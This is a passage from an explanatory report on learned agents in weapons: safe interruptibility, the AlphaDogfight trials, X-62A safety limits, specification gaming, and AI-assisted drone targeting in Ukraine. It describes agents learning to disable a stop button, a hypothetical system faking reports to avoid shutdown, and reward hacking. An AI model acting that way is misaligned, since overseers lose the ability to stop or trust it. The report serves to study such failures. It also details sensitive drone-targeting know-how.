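An agent can also learn from interruptions to its neighbours. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, which deters Adam from braking even though his brake still works.

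Because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the requirement of eventual optimality with two others. The agents must keep exploring everything, and the way each updates its estimates must not depend on the probability of interruption. Agents that observe everyone's actions can meet these requirements with Q-learning. Those that observe only their own actions fail, even in a game with two players and two moves, because interrupting one changes the other's rewards for no reason the other can observe. They succeed if they receive a signal whenever any agent has been interrupted and discard those steps. Engineers training a drone swarm in simulation could easily supply that signal.

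### Moving the agent into a simulation

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) propose hiding the interruption from the agent. When someone presses the button, the agent's sensors receive data from a virtual copy of its surroundings and its commands go to a virtual body, while the person steers the real machine to safety. The agent goes on earning reward in the simulation, so it never experiences a loss that it could prevent by disabling the button.

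They tested this with Q-learning on a small grid, running 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each. The agent earned 10 points for each step on a goal square and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes pressed a button that moved the agent away from the goal. The agent could disable the button by going to its square.

| Condition | Points per trial | Did the agent disable the button? |
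|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions during training, with the virtual world | 9,967 | No |

The agent lost only 22 points by disabling the button, equivalent to two steps away from the goal, and saved more than 4,000. The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible probably does not cover this case, because Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a change in the agent's own actions, whereas here the interruption moved the agent to another square whatever action it had chosen. Q-learning disregards whether an action was forced, but it does learn that the agent tends to be moved away from a particular square. The theorem therefore applies only if a stop command enters the training data as a change in the agent's action.

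Returning the agent to the real machine is the hardest step, because the machine may now be far from its task. Riedl and Harrison let a frozen copy of the agent drive the machine back while the original keeps learning in the simulation. They reunite the two once the machine reaches a state with the highest reward yet seen. When they skipped this stage, the score fell to 9,758. In a slightly different layout, the agent without this stage learned to disable the button every time, while the full version never did.

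The perfect score with the virtual world includes points for work done only in simulation. The real machine spent 263 steps away from the goal or returning to it, so its physical position would have earned only about 7,100 points. Riedl and Harrison do not prove that the method always works, and they concede that it gives no guarantee against an agent that can inspect and modify its own circuits. The method also needs a simulation that closely matches the real world, which is easy to build for a grid and much harder for a battlefield.

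A virtual world is of little use in flight to a weapon whose policy is frozen. The closest counterpart to such a weapon in Riedl and Harrison's experiment is the agent that was interrupted only after training, which lost over 40 per cent of its score and never touched the button. But if they had frozen the agent that was interrupted during training, it would have kept heading for the button in every later trial. A frozen policy keeps whatever it learned about being stopped, so an engineer needs to know how the simulator handled vetoes before trusting the policy on an armed aircraft.

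## Learned fighter pilots and game players: what narrow rewards have produced

Reinforcement learning has produced policies that beat a trained fighter pilot in simulation, and learned agents have since flown real F-16s. The simulated fights included no operator or veto, so the policies could not have learned an attack like the one in Hamilton's story. They did learn tactics that Air Force training rules forbid, because those tactics scored well.

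### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight contest in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether software could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams entered agents, which fought one against one in simulated F-16s armed only with guns. The simulator ran much faster than real time (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022), so an agent could fight many practice duels in quick succession.

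The fullest technical account of an entry is *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by Pope, Ide and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's second-placed agent. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent received both aircraft's positions, speeds and attitudes, with no sensor noise. It returned settings for the throttle and control surfaces. To do damage, it had to keep the opponent inside a cone 2 degrees wide extending from its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. Damage per second fell linearly from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or it flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

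An untrained agent almost never holds an opponent in such a narrow cone, so it learns little from rewards for damage alone. Pope and colleagues therefore used reward shaping, which adds smaller, more frequent rewards for behaviour that experts consider useful. They trained three policies to fly the aircraft, froze them, and then trained a fourth, the selector, to choose among them ten times a second.

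| Reward or penalty | Position policy | Two shooting policies | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for pointing at the opponent from behind | Yes | No | No |
| Penalty for pointing away from the opponent, whatever the side | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward for closing in from behind | Yes | No | No |
| Reward for having the opponent in the gun zone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for being in the opponent's gun zone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
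| Penalty for flying low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for getting too close from behind | Yes | No | No |

The reward formulas penalise an agent for approaching some dangers. The altitude penalty reaches half its full strength at 1,300 feet and nearly all of it at 1,200, so the agent loses reward well before it hits the 1,000-foot floor. But the table's only penalty for getting too close applies to an agent that is chasing its opponent from behind and might overshoot, so a near collision from the front carries no such penalty. An agent that flies straight at its opponent risks the penalty for being in the opponent's gun zone, but it can also earn the reward for having the opponent in its own. The shooting policies' reward did not depend on which side they attacked from, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

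The winning agent, from the small company Heron Systems, took this tactic further. It turned towards its opponent at the start of each fight, flew straight at it while firing, and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Heron's agent beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4 in the final. It then won 5–0 against a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Lockheed's agent also beat a human pilot 5–0.

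In training, Air Force pilots are not normally allowed to pass within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. The rule prevents collisions, but it also helps in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that Banger said after the match that the agent respected the F-16's physical limits but not the training rules that had shaped his own habits. He survived longer in each round as he tried to learn from the agent's methods, but he never hit it.

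The 5–0 score is weak evidence about real combat because, as DeMay and colleagues acknowledge, the agents had "perfect state information", whereas a real pilot has to work out where the enemy is from radar and eyesight. The contest is better evidence about rewards, since the published scoring did not penalise passing within 100 feet of an opponent, which a human pilot avoids even without a scoring rule against it. Such a pass only failed to earn damage points at the closest moment, because the gun zone began at 500 feet.

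### Side effects of training choices

Lockheed's agent also had an unwanted tendency to stop attacking inside 800 feet and manoeuvre for a better position, while Heron's agent kept attacking. This contributed to Lockheed's loss in the final. In many of these fights, Heron's aircraft survived the first exchange with only a little health left.

Pope and colleagues suspect that they "inadvertently trained our agent to allow giving away near victories". Practice fights often ended within moments of the first hit, so they gave both aircraft ten times the normal health to make the fights last longer. This made a good position for the next exchange worth more than a little extra damage now, but in the contest, where health was normal, there was often no next exchange. They had also left the opponent's health out of the agent's inputs, so the agent could not detect when one more second of fire would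 win.

When the team moved the finished agent to a different kind of graphics processor, the same network with the same inputs gave outputs that differed by around a millionth. Over a fight with 50 decisions a second, these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. The team solved this by cutting off the extra decimal places during training. If a weapon has the same problem, a test on one computer may not predict what the same policy will do on another.

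DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping tends to encourage behaviour that the designers did not intend. They preferred to start their agents on easy fights and gradually make the fights harder. This reduces the need for extra rewards, but the final score still has to include everything that matters, and someone would still have to think of a rule against near misses and add it.

### Learned agents in a real F-16

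After the contest, DARPA and the Air Force put learned agents aboard the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The first 12 flights, in December 2022, were against simulated opponents, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the dogfights included nose-to-nose passes, but the aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet, at 1,200 miles per hour. That is 20 times the distance of the closest passes in the simulator.

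Engineers constrained the agents in several ways. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, and engineers added them before the live flights. DefenseScoop reported that no method existed for formally verifying the agents, so the team also trained and tested them to follow rules on collisions, combat training and clear lines of fire. In the aircraft, the agents sent their commands through a restricted part of the flight controls. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, software "safety trips" limited how the aircraft could fly, helped it avoid collisions and restricted the use of weapons. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off by independent means.

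Kohler reports that the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights, and a speaker in the programme's video said that the agents broke no training rules. This is good evidence that the whole arrangement worked, but weaker evidence about the agents, since neither of them says how often the safety software intervened. The Air Force has also classified the dogfight results, so outsiders cannot tell how much following the rules hurt the agents' performance.

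A different set of X-62A flights shows in detail how software can limit a pilot without understanding the pilot's aims. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a program that continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn. It calculates *h*, the smallest margin by which the predicted path stays within its limits. It then mixes two commands:

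command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × turn command, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

The constant β sets how early the program steps in. When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally, but when the margin is zero or less, λ is 1 and the program flies the turn. For a geofence, *h* is a time. If β were 0.5 per second, the turn command's weight would be under 1 per cent with 10 seconds to spare and about 37 per cent with 2 seconds.

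In September 2024 a human pilot flew 14 tests of this program over five flights, and in some of them tried to break the limits it enforced. The program kept the aircraft within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and let it exceed a g-force limit only by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues designed the method to supervise AI pilots as well as human ones, but these flights did not test it with AI pilots. The method's predictions also ignore wind.

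Such a program could keep a drone like the one in Hamilton's story away from its operator. But it can only enforce limits that engineers can calculate from the aircraft's state, such as limits on altitude, which is easy to measure. It could not enforce a rule that depends on whether the people in a building are civilians, because no instrument measures that.

### Real sensors and real opponents

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed real sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things the X-62A's tests still lacked. The Air Force added real sensors in April 2026, when an agent used live infrared data to steer the X-62A towards a T-38 jet and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). A parallel experiment tested updated software for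 keeping an outside developer's agent within limits set by the operator. Integrating the new agents and testing them on the ground took three months, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

The programme has also expanded beyond dogfights and a single aircraft. In February, The Aviationist (2026) reported on an agent for evading missiles, again with test pilots aboard who could disengage it. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a human on the loop. Researchers have since submitted more than 30 proposals for X-62A tests in 2027 and 2028, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

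An agent that relies on an infrared sensor could fly a perfect intercept against the wrong aircraft. This error was not possible in AlphaDogfight, where the only other aircraft was the enemy and the simulator gave the agent the enemy's exact position.

A smaller experiment shows how a policy can behave in a situation its training never covered. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a drone that learned in simulation to intercept other aircraft. In six real flights against a stationary virtual target, the drone flew through the target's position, and in three of them it then turned back sharply to find the target again. Training episodes had always ended at that point, so the drone had never been rewarded or penalised for what it did next. The sharp turns did no harm because the target was virtual. A real interceptor that missed would still be flying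 fast and manoeuvring hard, perhaps close to friendly aircraft, and its designers would need to decide in advance what it should do.

Opponents can learn as well. Sandia National Laboratories' *Teaching drones to play tag* describes a 2026 project at the American government laboratory in which two small drones tried to reach a base guarded by two others. The guards followed proportional navigation, a standard formula for steering towards a moving target. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the attackers to make the guards crash into each other, and the tactic worked on real drones as well as in simulation.

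The reward was meant to produce these crashes. The drones that failed followed a predictable formula and had learned nothing, and an opponent that could practise against the formula in a simulator learned to exploit it. An enemy who knew how an army's interceptor drones steer could try the same thing, and might make them crash near the people they are protecting. The attacker would also need a good model of the hardware, because the Sandia team found some effects hard to simulate, such as a draining battery and the wind from a neighbouring drone's rotors.

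### Gaming the score and learning the wrong goal

The classic examples of badly chosen rewards are several years old and come from video games and simulated worlds. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat race that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored higher on average than human players. Scoring well on the objective as written while defeating its purpose is called specification gaming.

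In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, one team of agents, the hiders, earned points for staying out of sight, and the other, the seekers, earned points for finding them. The hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes and to lock ramps in place so that the seekers could not climb in. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground. The researchers wanted the seekers to find the hiders, but they had not meant to allow this method.

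A failure in the game CoinRun looks similar but has a different cause. The agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin elsewhere. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

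An engineer can tell the two apart by applying the original reward to the episode that went wrong. The box-riding seekers score well because they find the hiders. The CoinRun agent scores nothing when it misses the coin, so its reward was right and the training levels caused the failure. Changing the reward or the simulator would stop the box-riding, but fixing the CoinRun agent requires training levels with the coin in different places.

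The difference also affects when engineers can notice the problem. Specification gaming raises the score during training, so engineers can see it then if they watch the agent as well as its score. Goal misgeneralisation is invisible until conditions change. Suppose a drone trains in a simulator where missile launchers always stand at the end of a dirt road. The drone could pass every test there by flying to the end of the road, and later fly to a farmhouse at the end of a real dirt road.

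By the same test, Heron's head-on attacks are closer to specification gaming, because they won fights under the rules as written. They served DARPA's aim of showing that software could win a dogfight but would be a poor way to preserve a real aircraft, so whether they defeated the purpose depends on which purpose is meant. Lockheed's agent lost the final because of a habit that is closer to goal misgeneralisation. It sought a better position, which worked with the extra health it had in training but often failed without it.

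Some tricks learned in a simulator would not work on a real weapon. Riding a box relies on an error in the simulated physics, so a real robot that tried it would not move. But real aircraft can fly straight at an opponent, a trick that exploits a gap in the scoring, so scoring exploits are more dangerous to leave in a policy that will fly a real aircraft.

### Which of these failures could happen to a weapon?

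Colijn and Podar apply these ideas to autonomous weapons through a series of invented scenarios. They present the scenarios as risks of such weapons in general, but the scenarios require weapons with very different abilities. The most important differences are whether the weapon must keep learning after deployment and whether it must be free to choose among many kinds of target.

| Scenario | Must it learn after deployment? | Must it choose freely among targets? |
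|---|---|---|
| A drone attacks a target in a crowded market | No | No |
| A surveillance drone tracks aid convoys as enemy movements | No | No |
| A unit ignores a recall order | No | No |
| A system meant to reduce gunfire noise attacks building sites and fireworks | No | Yes |
| A surveillance system reports false enemies to avoid being shut down | Yes, unless it can plan | No |
| A weapon meant to weaken the enemy starts attacking bridges and power plants | Yes | Yes |

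The market scenario is the most realistic. The drone only has to recognise its target correctly and lack a rule about the people nearby, and any classifier will lack one if its developers left bystanders out. Colijn and Podar blame AI's lack of human values, but an ordinary guided missile lacks them too. The remedy is to restrict where and when the weapon may fire.

The convoy example is also plausible with a fixed model. If most lines of trucks in the training images were military, the drone could competently follow an aid convoy. Tracking the convoy kills nobody, so the harm depends on what happens to the drone's reports.

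Colijn and Podar classify the noise example as reward hacking, their term for gaming a measure of success. It could just as easily be goal misgeneralisation. If gunfire made the only loud bangs in the simulator, a policy frozen after training could have learned to attack bangs of every kind. If the simulator included fireworks and rewarded silence, attacking the fireworks would be reward hacking, which engineers could catch before deployment. In both cases, the attack is possible only if the weapon is allowed to fire at anything loud, so a narrower target profile would prevent it.

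The last two scenarios are further from the systems described so far. A system that reports false enemies to avoid shutdown must connect its reports with its own survival, which a frozen classifier cannot do. The weapon that moves on to power plants must change which targets it treats as useful during the war and be free to act on that change. Colijn and Podar describe it as "self-adapting", and the scenario depends on that property. They also suggest that weapons might adapt in unforeseen ways through "grokking", which normally means that a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Grokking happens during training, so it cannot change a frozen copy in the field.

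Their criticism of testing is stronger. They note that developers commonly split one dataset at random, then train on one part and test on the other. This method can miss failures. In CoinRun, a random split of the original levels would have put the coin on the right in both parts, so the agent would have passed. Testers need conditions that differ from training in ways the enemy or the terrain might produce.

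Lockheed's AlphaDogfight policies turned positions and speeds into control movements without classifying anything, and their unwanted habits came from rewards and training conditions. These fighter agents are a counterexample to Colijn and Podar's claim that every kind of machine learning depends on some sort of pattern or classification. Colijn and Podar conclude from that claim that regulation should focus on the classification algorithm, but a rule that covered only classifiers would have missed the AlphaDogfight policies.

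A frozen model has its own risk, which Colijn and Podar call degradation. It becomes less accurate as the war changes, for example when soldiers adopt new uniforms. Retraining the model can correct this, but then the weapon in the field is no longer the one that was tested. The X-62A team changed its agents almost daily, and sometimes flew a new version within hours. AFRL credits the safety trips with making this possible, because the limits on the aircraft stayed in place whichever agent was flying. An army that updates its weapons at that pace would need limits that are just as independent of the learned software, including limits on what the weapon may attack.

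## How drone targeting in Ukraine divides into guidance and classification

With most AI-assisted drones in Ukraine, a pilot has determined what the weapon may attack by picking out a vehicle on a video screen before the software takes over. The software then handles guidance, which means steering the weapon along a route and onto a chosen point. Classification is the separate task of assigning a possible target to a category. If no person chooses the target, that category determines what the drone hits.

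Good guidance cannot correct a bad choice of target. If someone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, a drone that steers well will kill the passengers more reliably than one that steers badly. In a few reported attacks, software seems to have chosen the target as well. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports this happening near Bakhmut in about mid-2024. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports it in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, where investigators found readable object-recognition code in the wreckage.

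### One attack, step by step

Suppose a crew sends a small drone to attack a supply truck a few kilometres behind the front. The table divides the attack into seven steps. "Learned" means the program's behaviour came from training on examples, and "hand-written" means an engineer wrote the rule.

| Step | Input | Output | Usual method | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Camera images, motion sensors, stored satellite pictures | Estimated position | Learned or hand-written image matching | Snow or bare fields match the wrong place, or nothing |
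| Detection | One video frame | Boxes around possible objects | Learned | Misses a distant or half-hidden vehicle |
| Classification | The image inside each box | A category and a score | Learned, often in the same network as detection | Labels a farm lorry as an army truck |
| Choice | The boxes, categories and scores | One target, or none | A pilot's decision or a hand-written rule | Picks the wrong object |
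| Tracking | The chosen box and the next frame | The box's new position | Hand-written or learned | Slides onto something nearby |
| Steering | The box's position, the drone's speed and tilt | Motor commands | Hand-written formula | Overshoots a moving target |
| Detonation | A signal from a contact switch or other fuze | An explosion | Electrical or mechanical | Goes off against a branch, or not at all |

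Drones navigate by camera because both armies jam satellite signals. The Ukrainian defence ministry says a pilot first flies its "middle strike" drones, which reach up to 200 kilometres behind the front, to a designated square on the map. Onboard software then takes over and compares the roads, rivers and contours below with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, 2026).

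Camera navigation needs ground with recognisable features. Drones from the American maker Skydio estimate their movement partly from successive pictures. At first they could do this only below 30 metres, because the ground offered too few features from higher up. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS. Small errors also add up when the camera finds nothing to match. If a drone's position estimate drifts by 2 metres for every 100 flown, it will be 200 metres off after the drone crosses 10 kilometres of snow-covered fields, and the drone may search a village street instead of the road outside the village.

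Detection depends on how many pixels the target fills. A cheap camera might spread a 90-degree view over 640 pixels. At 500 metres, each pixel then covers about 1.6 metres, so a 7-metre truck is four or five pixels wide. A 1,920-pixel camera with a 30-degree view would give the same truck about 50 pixels, but the drone would have to sweep the camera from side to side to search the same ground. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard says that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target covers only a few pixels.

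A classifier can return only the categories its developers gave it. According to CSIS, the software in ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on kit, has categories for infantry, tanks, artillery, civilian cars and minivans. A model without civilian categories may assign a van to the closest military category. Adding civilian categories can make a weapon safer, but only if its target profile excludes them.

A hand-written rule for choosing a target can be as short as "take the highest-scoring box labelled 'truck' inside the search area, provided its score is above 0.8". Official accounts of Ukrainian practice are unclear about whether a person or such a rule makes the choice. The June 2026 account that Euromaidan Press reported describes the system recognising a valid target, putting a tracking marker on it and diving, but doesn't mention anyone confirming the marker. Two months later, Ukraine's Ministry of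 Defence stated in *Smart weapons* that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target.

Both statements could be true if the pilot confirms each marker, or if the ministry counts sending a drone to a particular square as the decision. In the second case, the drone would probably be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, unless an officer had already identified the particular vehicles it was to attack.

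Someone also has to decide what the drone does if no object passes the rule. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said in December 2026 that when jamming prevents identification, some Russian drones keep searching while their fuel lasts. Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete* reports that others may strike without identifying a target precisely. If a drone is set to strike anyway, even an excellent classifier gives little protection.

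Once a drone has a target, its tracker has to find that target again in every frame of video. A simple tracker stores a small picture of the target, such as a truck, and searches the next frame for the patch that most resembles it. Because the truck grows and turns in view, the program keeps replacing the stored picture, and each replacement can include a little more background until the picture is mostly road. A drone that covers 500 metres at 25 metres per second, filming 30 frames a second, needs 600 correct matches in a row. A tracker that slips once in 1,000 frames on average keeps its lock for the whole distance 55 per cent of the time, and one that slips once in 10,000 frames does so 94 per cent of the time.

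The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The footage doesn't show which step failed, but guidance could have failed without any misclassification. If a drone loses a target that a person chose, it may run the detector again to find it. The attack then depends on classification as well, because the detector may select a different vehicle.

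Steering turns the box's position into motor commands. Under proportional navigation, the formula the guard drones followed in Sandia's experiment, the drone turns at a fixed multiple, often between 3 and 5, of the rate at which the direction to the target changes. If that direction stays the same while the distance shrinks, the drone and target are on a collision course, and the drone flies straight on. A contact switch then sets off the explosive. Nothing at this stage checks what the target is, so the switch closes the same way against a bus as against a tank.

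### When the pilot chooses the target

Terminal guidance automates the last part of this chain and leaves the choice of target to a person. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of a public event, Gregory Allen gives the example of a remote drone pilot who finds a soldier on a motorcycle. The pilot marks the soldier as the target, and software uses the camera images to stay locked on. Allen compares this to a heat-seeking missile that follows a visible image instead of the heat of a jet engine.

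CSIS describes the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission and flies the drone by video to the target area. If jamming breaks the link, a cruise-control mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. After the pilot confirms a target and switches on the lock, the drone needs no further input, though the pilot can still adjust the aim slightly if the link works. The VGI-9 locks onto whatever point the pilot selects, so a pilot could use it to hit an ambulance or a tree.

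A competing module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100. The pilot flips one switch to activate it. One algorithm then tracks the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps refining the target's outline.

Pilots hand over control mainly because of radio interference. They typically select the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, the range at which Russian tactical jammers tend to operate, according to a Ukrainian deputy minister quoted by Janes. Video lag is another reason. CSIS reports that it can last two or three seconds, during which a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 50 to 75 metres.

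With terminal guidance, the pilot approves the attack once, before the final approach, and may be unable to stop it afterwards. At 25 metres per second, a drone that locks on from 1,000 metres takes 40 seconds to reach its target. If the target is a truck, a family could drive up beside it in that time, or the soldiers inside could try to surrender. Locking on from further away makes the drone less vulnerable to jamming but lengthens the time in which nobody can call off the attack.

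Ukraine divides the work similarly against incoming drones. The minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that the operator of an interceptor selects the target with one click, and that software then recognises it and homes in as the interceptor approaches. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) puts the automated share of the kill at 95 per cent in its headline. The operator's click still determines which aircraft the interceptor pursues, unless the software recognises the wrong one.

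Developers want to remove the pilot's choice of target as well. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, chief executive of The Fourth Law, told the BBC in *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that a soldier will only need to press a button on a phone, and the drone will find the target itself. Such a weapon would depend on its detector to select the people it kills.

### How a detector learns what to flag

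Developers train a detector on pictures in which people have drawn a box around each relevant object and labelled it. For a new picture, the detector returns many candidate boxes, each with a score for whether it contains an object and a probability for each category. Training reduces a penalty called the loss, which in a common design has three parts:

loss = box error + object error + category error

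The box error measures how badly a predicted box fits the one a person drew. A common version divides the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover, then subtracts the result from 1. If the drawn box is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, they overlap by 600 pixels and together cover 1,000, so the error is 0.4. The object error penalises a high score where the labellers marked nothing and a low score where they marked something. The category error is usually the same as an ordinary classifier's. Developers decide how much weight each error gets.

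The loss measures errors only on the training pictures, so if none of them contains an ambulance, no part of it directly discourages the detector from labelling ambulances as army trucks. If one picture in 1,000 contains an ambulance, a detector that mislabels every ambulance will have an average loss only slightly higher than one that labels them all correctly. Developers can add pictures of ambulances, buses and tractors, or increase the penalty for mislabelling them, but somebody has to think of each kind of object the drone might encounter.

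Bondar found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets. This lets the models run on cheap chips, and developers can retrain them quickly when the Russians change their camouflage. But a small dataset is likely to contain fewer kinds of weather and fewer civilian vehicles. Euromaidan Press gives the example of a model that becomes unreliable when snow covers the ground.

An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told the same outlet that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot, although developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. An army is more likely to notice this failure than a false alarm, because a pilot may see the tank that the software missed. If a drone without a radio link hits the wrong vehicle behind enemy lines, its own side may never find out.

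After training, developers set a confidence threshold, and the program ignores every box that scores below it. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed targets. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, showed Euromaidan Press a model that he said identified Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. Its scores reached 90 per cent for some nearby vehicles and were lower for distant ones. With a threshold of 85 per cent, the drone would therefore have to fly closer to many distant targets before it could attack them.

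### What the hit rates measure

Bondar's best-known finding is that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage a target from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Crews often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the success rates, since a successful engagement takes about eight drones on average at a 12 per cent success rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent. She also reports that software which once recognised targets from 300 metres can now lock on from about 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions.

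CSIS also reports that the best pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without this help, so their success rate would rise by a smaller factor, about 1.4 to 2.7. The figures come largely from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, and no controlled trial supports them. Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning* that Azhnyuk later gave a more modest estimate for his own product, saying it made strikes two to four times more effective.

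A hit rate is also weak evidence of whether the crew chose the right target. If pilots mistakenly choose a civilian vehicle in 2 per cent of 1,000 attacks, raising the success rate from 15 to 75 per cent increases hits on military targets from 147 to 735 and hits on civilian vehicles from 3 to 15. Civilian vehicles still make up 2 per cent of hits, but the same number of launches hits five times as many of them.

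In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested these systems for almost two years still called them "raw". According to the Institute for the Study of War, the cameras on small drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and the drones had trouble following moving ones. Sixteen months later, the Ukrainian government tested seven companies' drones on nearly the same two problems.

In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a September 2026 test it ran with Brave1, the state's defence-technology programme. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The seven companies had up to three attempts each and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

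This is progress, but two hits out of three is a lenient standard. A drone that hits with probability *p* on each attempt passes with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so one that hits half the time also passes half the time. If all seven drones were equally good, they would need a hit rate of about 76 per cent to average six passes. That is close to Bondar's 70–80 per cent, although seven companies are too few for a precise estimate.

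The test was mainly about guidance, since a drone could pass without being able to distinguish an armoured vehicle from a delivery van. The ministry mentions only one vehicle and does not say whether the pilot or the software picked it out.

These systems are spreading quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million it contracted that year. According to Trench Art, AI guidance was first used on a large scale in small quadcopters in 2025, then in longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The ministry says that successful strikes using AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, and it wants computer vision on every front-line drone. The increase could come entirely from using more drones, so it doesn't show that each one has become more accurate.

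### Twenty trucks among a thousand objects

Now suppose no pilot chooses the target. A drone searches an area that holds 20 military trucks and 980 other objects, such as cars, tractors and sheds. Its classifier finds 95 per cent of the trucks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other objects. It flags 19 trucks and about 20 other objects, so about half its targets are wrong.

The developers might never have seen this problem. If they tested the same classifier on equal numbers of trucks and other objects, only about 2 per cent of the objects it flagged would have been wrong. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the proportion of objects that really are military trucks. If that proportion is *b*, and the classifier finds a fraction *h* of the trucks and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of everything else, then

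share of targets that are wrong = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *hb*]

To bring the share down to 1 per cent in this area while still finding 19 trucks, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one in 5,000 of the other objects.

Raising the threshold reduces the share of wrong targets. Suppose the classifier now finds 80 per cent of the trucks and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of the other objects. It flags 16 trucks and about two other objects, so 11 per cent of its targets are wrong. But if the army sends the same drone to an area with only two trucks among 1,000 objects, more than half its targets will be wrong again, so the choice of search area affects the error rate as much as the choice of threshold.

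A single target's score can mislead for the same reason. Suppose 80 per cent of the objects that score 0.8 are trucks in a test with equal numbers of trucks and other objects. In the area with 20 trucks among 1,000 objects, only about 8 per cent of the objects with that score would be trucks.

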